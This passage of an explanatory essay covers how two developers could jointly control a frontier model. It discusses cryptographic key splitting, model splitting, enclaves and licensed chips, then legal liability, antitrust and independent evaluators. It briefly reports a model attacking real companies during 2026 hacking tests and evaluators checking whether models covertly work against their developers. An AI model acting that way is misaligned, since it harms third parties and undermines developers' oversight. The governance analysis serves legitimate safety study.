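The person who set up the scheme then destroys the 7 and the 3. A and C can later recover the key because two points determine a straight line. Between x = 1 and x = 3, the value goes from 10 to 5, a change of −5, which is the same as 6 modulo 11. This change covers two steps, so each step adds 3. Going back one step from A's share gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7.

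A learns nothing about the key from its share alone, because each of the eleven possible keys fits that share with exactly one multiplier, and all the multipliers were equally likely. A key of 0 would mean the multiplier was 10, a key of 1 would mean it was 9, and so on up to a key of 10 and a multiplier of 0. Ordinary arithmetic would leak information, since with a positive multiplier A could tell that the key was less than 10. Real keys are numbers of up to 78 digits, but the method is the same. A six-of-nine rule uses a curve that takes six points to determine, instead of a straight line.

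With secret sharing, whoever combines A's and C's shares learns the key and can keep it. B's consent would then matter only until the model was first unlocked. Joint operators need a way to use the model repeatedly without either of them ever holding the complete key or the complete weights.

### Dividing the model itself

The space station's partners can divide responsibility by module, but A and B can't divide a model's weights that way because neither half works alone. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed using this dependence to prevent either party from running the model without the other.

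A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In this scheme, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the others. During training, Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the result to Bob. He runs it through his layers, measures the error, and sends back what Alice needs to correct her weights. Neither can train or run the model without the other, so either can stop it by not replying. This is close to the rule suggested earlier for dangerous systems, in which either partner can stop the model but both are needed to restart it.

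The scheme protects Alice only if Bob would need a lot of training to replace her layer. To measure how much, Martic and colleagues assumed an attacker who had everything, including all the training data, except the missing part. They trained a network, reset one part to random values, and counted how much training it took to restore the original performance. They tested two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three systems that learn by trial and error in games and simulated environments.

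Full recovery often cost around 40% of the original training. Oddly, the number of missing weights made little difference.

| Missing part | Share of the network's weights | Cost of full recovery, compared with the original training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's first layer | 0.1% | 39% |
| AlexNet's largest layer | 65% | 41% |
| First layer of A3C, a game-playing system | 0.6% | 66% |
| A3C's largest layer | 93% | 33% |

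These figures are medians for the fastest retraining method the researchers tried. A thief who accepts a slightly worse model needs much less retraining. With ResNet50's first layer missing, getting 90% of the way back to the best result took only about 2% of the training originally needed to reach that level.

The design of the test may also have affected the AlexNet numbers. Engineers usually train a network with large adjustments at first and smaller ones later, and accuracy tends to jump when the adjustments shrink. The first reduction came after 60,000 batches of images in the original training and after 30,000 in the retraining. For every AlexNet layer, reaching the 90% level took exactly 50% of the original training, which matches the ratio of 30,000 to 60,000. An attacker who shrank the adjustments sooner might therefore have finished sooner. Martic and colleagues thought that much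 faster methods probably existed, and noted that an attacker might also have recorded the signals that passed between the partners.

Splitting the weights adds almost no computation, although the partners have to exchange data constantly. Each partner sees its own share of the weights in full and trusts that the other will not pay to rebuild the rest. If a model cost $1 billion to train and rebuilding costs 40% of that, a partner would have to spend $400 million. That would deter a small firm, but a large one might find it worth paying because it is less than the cost of training the whole model.

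### Training without a complete copy

Engineers have since applied the idea to language models. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes how strangers could pool their computers over the internet, train a model together and share the income from it. This works only if no participant can obtain the whole model, so each holds just a few consecutive layers.

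But a participant could leave and rejoin under new names until he had collected every part. They solve this by repeatedly changing the parts so that pieces from different times don't fit together. Suppose one participant's part of the model multiplies a number by 6 and the next participant's multiplies it by 5, for a total of 30. The first participant doubles his number to 12 and the second halves hers to 2.5, which still makes 30. Later, he multiplies his by 5 to get 60 and she divides hers by 5 to get 0.5. A thief who took the 12 after the first change and the 0.5 after the second has a useless model that multiplies by 6 instead of 30. The real system makes these changes with large grids of random numbers instead of 2 and 5, so that a thief can't guess them.

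After 10,000 such changes, two small language models performed practically the same as at the start. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the response time, 0.1% to the network traffic and 10% to the memory use. In the attack test, the thief had every layer of a model with a billion weights, but each layer came from a different time. Repairing the stolen model took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch.

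These are good results, but they come from simulations on a single machine, with models hundreds of times smaller than the one Microsoft and NVIDIA trained in 2021. The method also assumes that most participants are honest and that an attacker controls only a tiny fraction of the computers, whereas two developers would probably control about half each. If A always holds the same half of the layers, it cannot collect the other half, so changing the parts adds little protection. A's temptation to cheat then depends on what it costs to retrain half of a frontier model, which neither group measured.

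Long and colleagues acknowledge a more serious drawback. If nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect or disable them, which makes safety testing harder and could help people who want to run a harmful model without fear of a takedown. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), which describes the same kind of model, calls this the "No-Off Problem". Either of two partners can stop a model by withdrawing, but one withdrawal has no effect when there are hundreds of participants and spare copies of every part.

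### Computing on hidden numbers

In secure multi-party computation, the partners split every weight into shares and do the model's arithmetic on the shares. Suppose that the arithmetic is modulo 11 and one of the weights is 6. Partners A and B hold the shares 9 and 8, which add up to 17, or 6. To multiply the weight by 4, A works out 9 × 4 = 36, or 3, and B works out 8 × 4 = 32, or 10. Their results add up to 13, or 2, which is correct because 6 × 4 = 24, or 2. A and B each keep their own result as a share for the next calculation, and they combine shares only for the final answer.

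*Federated Inference* (2026) describes how to run whole models this way, with the customer's question also split into shares, and nobody sees the weights. But when both numbers in a multiplication are in shares, as they are in most of a model, the partners have to exchange messages to complete it. In 2018 Martic and colleagues put the computing required at more than 24 times the normal amount, plus over 16 bytes of messages for each multiplication. The 2021 Microsoft and NVIDIA model needs roughly 530 billion multiplications per word. At that rate, A and B would exchange about 8.5 terabytes for every word, eight times the size of the model.

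Newer methods may do much better than the 2018 figures, but *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) still describes the communication as substantial and points out that all parties have to be online.

The method protects the weights as long as the holders don't pool their shares. Pooling is a risk for a customer who wants to hide a question from both firms, but it is harmless for joint control because it requires both A and B to consent.

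Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A cloud company could run the model without being able to read the weights, the questions or the answers. A and B would each hold a share of the key that decrypts the answers, so in effect both would have to consent to each answer. They would be trusting the mathematics and each other to take care of the key, but not the cloud company.

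In 2018, this encryption required more than 1,000 times the normal computing and memory, which would make a ten-second answer take nearly three hours. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* gives ResNet-20, an image classifier far smaller than a frontier model, as its example of a network that researchers have run under this encryption.

### Protected hardware

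The most practical option today is probably a hardware enclave, a sealed-off area inside a processor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains how it works. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, which uses them to encrypt everything that leaves the processor, including data it stores in memory. Software outside the enclave, even the machine owner's, can't read what is inside. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it is genuine and is running a particular program.

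A and B could encrypt the weights, split the key between them, and have each firm's server check the enclave's attestation before sending its share. The enclave would combine the shares, decrypt the weights and run the model without either firm seeing the key or the weights.

Recent systems contain most of the parts needed to split the keys to a model. *EigenAI* (2026) divides a key among several servers, which release their shares only to an enclave that has proved what software it is running. That key protects customers' requests and the model's outputs, but not the weights. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), one party owns the question and another owns an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a model to a particular task. Each owner checks the enclave separately before sending its secret, and the cloud company that runs the machine can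 read neither secret. Both owners must also approve the public parts of the model, since a change to those could alter what the private weights do.

That last requirement would let B approve one version of the model with one set of behaviour rules, because an attestation identifies the exact software. If A changed either, the enclave's attestation would no longer match and B's server would withhold its share. The two-key rule would then apply to updates as well as to the first release.

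Enclaves should be much faster than encrypted arithmetic, because the chip works with unencrypted data inside them. But the partners have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the people who reviewed the software, and the security of the building. If the machines are in A's data centre, A has the best opportunity to tamper with them, so B might insist on a neutral site. Google DeepMind considers enclaves easier to use for running a model than for training one.

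| Method | Who sees the weights | Main cost | What the partners rely on | If B withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model splitting | Each partner sees its own part | Constant traffic between the partners | The expense of rebuilding the missing part | The model stops |
| Secure multi-party computation | Nobody | Very heavy traffic, and over 24 times the computing in 2018 | The holders keeping their shares apart | The model stops |
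| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody | Over 1,000 times the computing in 2018 | The mathematics and the safety of the key | The model runs, but nobody can read its answers |
| Protected hardware | Nobody outside the chip | Special chips, and checks before each start | The manufacturer, the software and the building | The model runs until it next needs the key |

The last column shows a weakness of protected hardware. The model can't start without B's consent, but an enclave that already has the key can keep running the model after B withdraws that consent. To let B stop it, the partners need permission that expires.

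### Chips that need a fresh licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building such permission into AI chips. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a minor but essential operation, such as adding numbers. A circuit starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip, who returns a signed licence for that number. The licence adds to the allowance, each operation uses some of it, and the circuit stops working when the allowance reaches zero. Each licence is valid for only one random number, so it can't be reused.

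A thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Ten thousand circuits would take up only about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, so that stealing one party's signing key would not be enough. If A and B were those parties, either could stop the chips by declining to sign.

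But the stop would be slow. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't shut everything down. With a three-day licence, B might have to wait three days for the model to stop. A ten-minute licence would stop it sooner, but a cut cable could then leave an ambulance service without directions. A and B would still need an ordinary emergency stop that acts at once, with the licences as a backup in case A ignores it.

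A licence also controls the chip rather than the model, so a partner with a copy of the weights could run them on older chips without the circuits. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, discuss a remedy called model locking. The chips encrypt any weights that leave them, and only an approved body, or several parties acting together, can grant the key. They expect model locking to need one to five years of research, and warn that it would not stop the laboratory that trained the model from misusing the model internally. Belfield describes chips that would start a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, outline a broader system that could support licences from one government or from several parties.

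None of this technology is commercially available. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 proposals of this general kind and placed Petrie's circuits among those that still need research and development. He cited estimates that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) listed shared control of models among the unsolved problems and called many of the tools they discussed "hypothetical and speculative".

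Two developers could perhaps move faster than these estimates suggest, because they would need the chips only in their own data centres rather than worldwide. They might also manage with weaker protection. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That could suit partners with a contract, since B could penalise A for a broken seal, but A might already have the weights by the time B discovered the broken seal.

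### Bad decisions, stray copies and lost keys

Even a perfect lock controls only whether the model runs. Anthropic and Irregular both wanted the hacking tests of 2026 to go ahead, so both would have approved the run, and the model would still have attacked real companies. As with any second key, B's approval adds little if B relies on the same tests as A. Frequent approvals also become routine, and if A and B must each sign a licence every morning, somebody will soon automate the signing.

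Joint control also ends as soon as one partner has an unencrypted copy of the weights. The partners must set up the protection before training begins, because a firm that trains the model in the ordinary way has the weights from the start. After training, researchers will still want direct access to study or adjust the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting very valuable models, would confine such work to isolated networks, each inside a single building, and would limit how fast data can leave. At a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobytes a second, text answers could leave easily, but a terabyte of weights would take nearly four months.

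The same standard forbids direct network connections between these isolated networks. Splitting the model's layers between A's and B's own data centres would break this rule, because it requires constant traffic between the two. To comply, A and B would have to put both halves in one building, and whoever controls the building might be able to reach both.

Even without the weights, A may be able to train another model to imitate the shared one, given enough access to its answers. The copy would probably be worse, but A could run it without B's key.

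The last danger is losing a key. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed all the signing keys, the chips would never work again, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. A key split between two holders can be lost even without an attacker, because both shares are needed to recover it. If each holder has a 2% chance of losing its share, and the losses are independent, the chance that they can't recover the key is about 4%. With three holders, any two of whom can recover the key, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But the third holder can then help one developer unlock the model over the other's objection.

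A missing share matters most when the model needs an urgent repair. Suppose engineers at A find a fault that lets users extract instructions for a weapon. The corrected version is new software, so the enclave needs B's approval to run it, and B's keyholder is on a plane. The lock stays closed whether B objects or is only absent. A and B could prepare by approving an older version and a restricted version in advance, and letting either partner switch to one of them without the other's consent. A could then remove the dangerous ability at once and install the repair once B's keyholder lands and approves it.

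## Who is answerable in law for a jointly run model

If a model can run only when both of its developers authorize it, both have taken part in whatever it does next. Someone harmed by the model might then sue either developer or both. No frontier model is known to have two equal operators, so no court appears to have ruled on one, but European judges have spent years on a similar question about personal data.

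### Joint control of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A firm that handles data only on a controller's instructions, such as a company that hosts the controller's files, is a processor and has fewer duties. Under Article 26, parties that "jointly determine the purposes and means of processing" are joint controllers. They must agree openly on who carries out each duty, in particular who tells people what is happening to their data and who answers their requests to see or delete it.

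It takes little to become a joint controller. In November 2011 the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, in northern Germany, ordered an education company called Wirtschaftsakademie to take down its Facebook page, because neither it nor Facebook had told visitors that Facebook was collecting data about them through cookies. Wirtschaftsakademie replied that the authority should pursue Facebook instead, and it had a reasonable case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018) explains that Facebook's terms were non-negotiable and that the company received only anonymous statistics about its visitors.

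The court still held Wirtschaftsakademie jointly responsible. The company could ask for statistics on the age, occupation or shopping habits of the people it wanted to reach, so it helped decide what Facebook did with visitors' data and why. The German authority could also act against the company without first asking the regulator in Ireland, where Facebook had its European subsidiary, to intervene.

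A year later the court limited the scope of joint responsibility in a case about Fashion ID, a German online clothing shop that had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it or had a Facebook account. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The operator of a website that features a Facebook ‘Like’ button* (2019), Fashion ID could be a joint controller for collecting the data and sending it to Facebook, because both companies gained from this, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The shop had to inform its visitors, and obtain any consent it relied on, only for collecting and sending the data.

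Both rulings applied an older directive, but the GDPR kept the idea of joint control.

### Unequal responsibility, full liability

The Wirtschaftsakademie judgment adds that joint responsibility "does not necessarily imply equal responsibility". Partners may take part at different stages and to different degrees, so an authority has to consider what each one did. This is close to the approach Bovens thought fairest, which judges each participant by its actual contribution.

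A person with a claim doesn't have to wait for that judgement. Article 26 lets people exercise their rights against any of the controllers, whatever the controllers have agreed. Under the compensation rules in *CHAPTER VIII Remedies, liability and penalties*, each controller responsible for the damage is liable for all of it, and one that pays in full can recover the others' shares. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

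The two rules are compatible because full liability determines who must pay the compensation first, while the degree of responsibility determines how the partners then divide it. A visitor to a website can't see the contract between the shop and Facebook, and would struggle to prove that one of them was 70% to blame. The partners have the contract, the records and the lawyers, so the law leaves them to settle their shares between themselves.

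If A and B decide together to keep their customers' conversations and use them to train the next version of their model, they are probably joint controllers, even if only A's engineers read the conversations. If A alone later decides to search the same records for people to advertise to, A is the sole controller for the advertising. B would still have to answer for its part in collecting the conversations and giving A access to them.

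Splitting the model's key between A and B could strengthen the case that both are controllers. One sign of joint control is that the processing could not happen without both parties, and a split key ensures this. Hiding the conversations from A and B in a hardware enclave wouldn't help them, because a party can be a controller without seeing any data. An escrow company that holds a share of the key for a fee, and has no use of its own for the data, would more likely be a processor.

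The partners can't change these roles by renaming them in the contract. If they call B a processor but B helps choose which conversations go into training, a regulator will look at what B does. A partner that wants fewer duties has to give up some influence. That trade is fair, but some partners won't notice they have made it.

### Who is the provider under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the provider as the entity that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also document the model, though providers of free and open-source models can be exempt if the model poses no systemic risk. If the model took more than 10²⁵ operations to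 train, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test it for dangers, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will.

The EU AI Act has no category of joint provider. Under the European Commission's July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is typically the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contract, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since August 2, 2026,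 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Having a single provider gives the Commission one point of contact, but it can leave the partner in that role with duties it cannot carry out alone. If A is the coordinator but B assembled the training data on its own computers, A must publish a summary of data it may never have seen. If the Commission orders a recall, A has to withdraw the model from B's customers as well as its own. A would therefore need a contract that obliges B to hand over the records and carry out the recall.

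With two equal partners there may be no coordinator, which leaves the consortium itself as the provider. That works if A and B have founded a joint company. If they have only a contract, the consortium has no staff and no bank account, and it isn't clear whom the Commission would fine. The question is harder still if A and B each sell the model under their own brand, since the definition of a provider then seems to fit both. The safest course would be to name one provider in the contract, give it the powers it needs, and ask the Commission in advance whether it agrees.

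The partners also have some choice over who the provider is. LexBlog describes a developer that supplies its model to another firm outside the EU, which then builds the model into a product for Europeans. The developer is still the provider unless it has clearly excluded use of the model in the EU, in which case the second firm becomes the provider. So if A excludes the European market and B sells there anyway, B takes on the provider's duties.

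### When a partner changes the model

A firm that retrains someone else's model can also become a provider. The European Commission says this happens only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose developer A trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Developer B could then use up to 10²⁶ operations for further training without becoming a provider. Beyond that, B would have to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the model posed systemic risk, B would also take on the full set of safety duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

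That summary also gives fixed thresholds for firms that can't find out how much computing the original model took. For models with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, which is a thirtieth of B's allowance in this example. As a partner in the project, B could hardly claim that it couldn't find out how much computing was used.

The rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt a model to their own work. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of danger. B could train the model to stop refusing to help with weapons using a tiny fraction of the original computing, far below the threshold. The guidelines would not normally treat B as the provider of the altered model, though B might have other duties as the maker of a product that contains it. A and B should therefore agree that any change to the behaviour rules triggers a new safety review, however little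 computing it takes.

### Developers in American state law

The main American rules for frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer must publish information about a new model when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A "large" frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The penalty for a breach can reach $1 million.

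That definition doesn't prevent two companies from both being developers of one model, but the law has no rule on whether one company's incident report also fulfills the other's duty to report, or on what happens if the two publish incompatible frameworks. They could solve the first problem by filing a joint report. The second is harder, because each company would have publicly promised to follow its own framework.

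The definition also refers to the computing that "the person" has used or intends to use. If A and B each contribute half of a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the model exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but each partner has used only 8 × 10²⁵ operations. On a literal reading, neither is a frontier developer. A court might well reject this reading and attribute the whole run to both. The problem does not arise for evenly split runs above 2 × 10²⁶ operations, because each half exceeds the threshold by itself.

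The revenue test has a similar gap. SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share its owner. Two independent partners are not each other's affiliates. If they set up a joint company that owns the model and has no sales yet, the company counts as large only if at least one partner with enough revenue controls it. A partner with 61% of the votes clearly controls the company, but if the votes are split 50–50, each partner could argue that it does not.

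New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, so two partners who split the cost of a $150 million run equally could each have argued that they had spent only $75 million. Under that version, a buyer that acquired all the rights to a model took over the developer's duties if the seller kept none of those rights. That clause covered one developer replacing another, not joint partners who both keep their rights. Later amendments brought the act close to California's, with the same $500 million revenue test but only 72 hours to report an incident. That deadline would be tight for partners who must first agree on what happened, so their contract should let either report alone.

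Illinois's SB 315 has its own definition of a developer, so partners who do business there can't assume that the same partners are answerable under it as under California or New York law.

### When one partner cannot pay

These laws mostly deal with documents, testing and reports, but someone injured by a model will care more about compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. In complicated cases, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult.

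The directive protects individuals and covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A business that loses money because a model gives bad advice has to rely on other law. Several companies can be liable for the same damage, including the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component. They are then jointly and severally liable, which means the injured person can claim the whole amount from any one of them.

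Suppose a health app built on A and B's model recommends dangerous doses of medicine, and a court finds both partners liable for €10 million of harm. Their contract makes A responsible for 70% and B for 30%. If B has paid the victims the full €10 million, it can claim €7 million from A, but this claim is worth little if A is insolvent.

| Situation | A pays in the end | B pays in the end | Victims receive |
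|---|---|---|---|
| Both partners can pay | €7 million | €3 million | €10 million |
| B is insolvent and has no money left | Nothing is recovered from B, so €10 million | €0 | €10 million |
| A is insolvent and has no money left | €0 | €10 million | €10 million |
| A is insolvent, but each partner owes only its own share | €0 | €3 million | €3 million |

In the last row, joint and several liability makes B bear a €7 million loss that would otherwise fall on the victims. The victims had no way to check A's finances, while B chose A as a partner and could have looked at its accounts.

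This rule is riskier for the partner with the smaller share. If A becomes insolvent and pays nothing, B pays more than three times its agreed share, whereas if B does, A pays about 1.4 times its own. Insolvent companies usually pay their creditors something, however. If A's creditors get 20% of what A owes them, B recovers €1.4 million of the €7 million it is owed and ends up paying €8.6 million.

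So a percentage split in a contract protects a partner only if the other can pay its share. B could ask A to insure the model's risks for a fixed minimum, or to provide a bank guarantee that B can draw on if A fails. If A and B also copy the space station partners' cross-waiver, they should exempt B's right to repayment from it. Otherwise, B could have to bear the full €10 million even when A is solvent.

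A and B might try to avoid the problem by putting the model into a joint company with limited liability. The company would then owe the €10 million, and the partners would normally lose no more than they had invested in it. But a partner that sells the app under its own name, or that made a defective component, can be liable in its own right. If the company has no money, victims may go uncompensated, so a regulator would have good reason to require insurance before it released anything.

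A partner can be liable without being at fault. Anadarko had to pay a penalty for the Macondo spill because it owned part of the well, although it had done nothing wrong. Under the directive, investing in a model would not by itself make B liable, but helping to develop the model could, even if B had voted against the release.

### Rivals who share a model

Two developers that run a model jointly could break competition law even if the model causes no accidents. Both the EU and the US forbid rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less. A and B remain rivals if each sells its own products based on the shared model. Yet they would have to discuss when to release the model and which customers to admit, and perhaps what to charge. Even exchanging plans can be illegal if it lets competitors predict each other's moves.

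Two US Supreme Court decisions indicate where the line might fall. In *Texaco v. Dagher* (2006), Texaco and Shell had combined their petrol businesses in the western United States into a joint company, which charged the same price for both brands. The court held that this was not automatically illegal price-fixing, because the two no longer competed in that market and the joint company was setting the price of its own products. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the league's 32 teams had licensed their trademarks through a company they jointly owned and given one manufacturer the exclusive right to make team hats. The court held that the teams were still separate businesses with their own interests, so antitrust law applied to their joint licensing. The licensing could still be lawful if it helped competition more than it harmed it.

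A and B would be closer to Texaco and Shell if they handed the model and all its sales to a single company and stopped competing in that market. They would be closer to the football teams if a joint board controlled the model while each partner kept its own customers. Full integration makes joint decisions easier to defend, but authorities may block the merger that creates it, especially if A and B are two of only four or five companies with frontier models.

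Congress has given some antitrust protection to companies that cooperate without merging. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. The partners can also register the venture by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. A successful antitrust plaintiff can normally collect three times its loss, but only its actual loss if the venture is registered. If a customer proved a loss of $50 million, registration would reduce the award from $150 million to $50 million, before interest and costs.

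The protection covers research, testing and some production, so A and B could probably register their joint training and safety tests. It doesn't generally cover marketing agreements, or exchanges of price and sales information that the research doesn't require. Decisions on release and customer access would therefore need a separate justification. Registration also makes the partners' names and the nature of the project public, which helps outsiders who would otherwise not know the project existed.

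The EU has a comparable exemption for joint research and development, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25%. Two leading AI developers might exceed that, depending on how the authorities define the market. If so, they could still defend the project on its merits, but without the certainty the exemption provides.

### The argument over a waiver

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether AI companies need a government antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver, according to Business Today. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the two companies and Google DeepMind could work together without one. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping one another with safety.

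Lehane is probably right about much of the everyday work. If A warns B that a certain trick makes models reveal how to build a weapon, customers lose nothing, and an antitrust case would be hard to make. But airlines that share accident data don't agree to fly fewer planes, whereas Amodei had just called for developers to slow down. An agreement between rivals to delay their models looks much more like a limit on output. The two developers in the earlier example, who would each gain $1 billion by waiting three more months, might have an excellent safety reason to wait, but their customers could still sue over the delay, so Anthropic's caution about that kind of cooperation makes sense.

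An informal assurance from the government would give only partial protection, because a private company could still sue. Congress could provide more protection, and Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, but any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year, according to the Bloomberg article, which Claims Journal carried.

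As described, that exemption would let A tell B about a dangerous fault in a model, but it would not cover a joint decision to postpone a release. The companies were meanwhile discussing an industry standards body, and Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that they could not rely on the US government to lead its creation. A body that publishes tests and lets each company decide how to respond carries less antitrust risk than one that tells them all when to release. A and B can't make separate release decisions because they share one model. They would need their lawyers present when they set the release date, and a written safety reason for any delay.

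## Independent observers: from the Korean armistice to AI companies

A written reason for delaying a release means little to the public unless an outsider can check it. The armies that stopped fighting in Korea in July 1953 had a similar problem, because each expected the other to rearm during the truce. They created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to watch both sides, but it could only observe and report.

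### Two members against two

Each side nominated two of the commission's four members. The UN Command, which the United States led, chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice agreement counted a country as neutral if its troops had not fought in Korea, so two of the Soviet Union's allies qualified.

Both sides had promised not to strengthen their forces. They could replace a worn-out tank or aircraft, but only with one of the same type. To check this, the commission had 20 inspection teams, each with officers from both pairs of countries. Ten teams watched ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South. The other ten were mobile and could investigate reported violations elsewhere. The teams could inspect weapons closely enough to tell whether they were reinforcements, but the agreement barred them from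 examining secret designs.

These rules looked symmetrical, but they made the UN Command easier to monitor than the North. Most of the UN Command's supplies arrived through a few large ports, where the teams could see them. The North had a long land border with China, and trains could cross it at places that no team was watching.

The commission also had no way to break a tie. When the UN Command complained about new aircraft in the North, the Swedish and Swiss members often disagreed with the Polish and Czechoslovak members about what the teams should inspect or what they had found. Only a report from a whole team was official, and reports from individual members were treated as information. The negotiators avoided the problem of ties in a separate commission for prisoners of war who refused to go home. It had the same four countries plus India, which chaired it, and decided by majority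 vote.

In May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South. It accused the North of evading inspection and the Polish and Czechoslovak members of helping it. The teams withdrew in June, and inspections in the North ended too. A year later the UN Command said it would no longer observe the limit on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States moved nuclear weapons into South Korea. Inspections had lasted less than three years, and they ended because the side that was easier to inspect would no longer accept them.

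The commission still exists, although North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, and no longer recognises it. Poland still takes part in some of its meetings in the South, and small Swedish and Swiss delegations remain beside the demilitarised zone. The Swedish and Swiss delegations observe American and South Korean military exercises, watch the UN Command investigate incidents, and report on whether the Command is keeping to the armistice. Their reports give outsiders a neutral account of one side's conduct, but nobody can check the other side's. Large armies on both sides have also discouraged a new war, so it is hard to say how much the commission has helped keep the peace.

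### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies began to admit independent observers in 2026. On September 12 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. By December both companies had signed up evaluators, but on different terms.

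Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR, the nonprofit it had earlier asked to investigate its test breaches. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Excluding the architecture resembles the Korean rule on secret designs and has the same drawback, because a system's design can affect how dangerous it is.

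OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and chose four assessors. Each has a particular task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
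| Goodfire | Models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. The placement is temporary, and if it started when OpenAI announced the programme, it will end around mid-March 2027.

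Critics objected mainly to how little the assessors could learn from ordinary staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

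An employee with a complaint about management might be especially hesitant to talk under those conditions. The public learned of the GPT-4 test in India partly from former staff, and an OpenAI director first heard of it in an informal conversation. An observer who could read the official records but not talk freely to people could easily have missed it.

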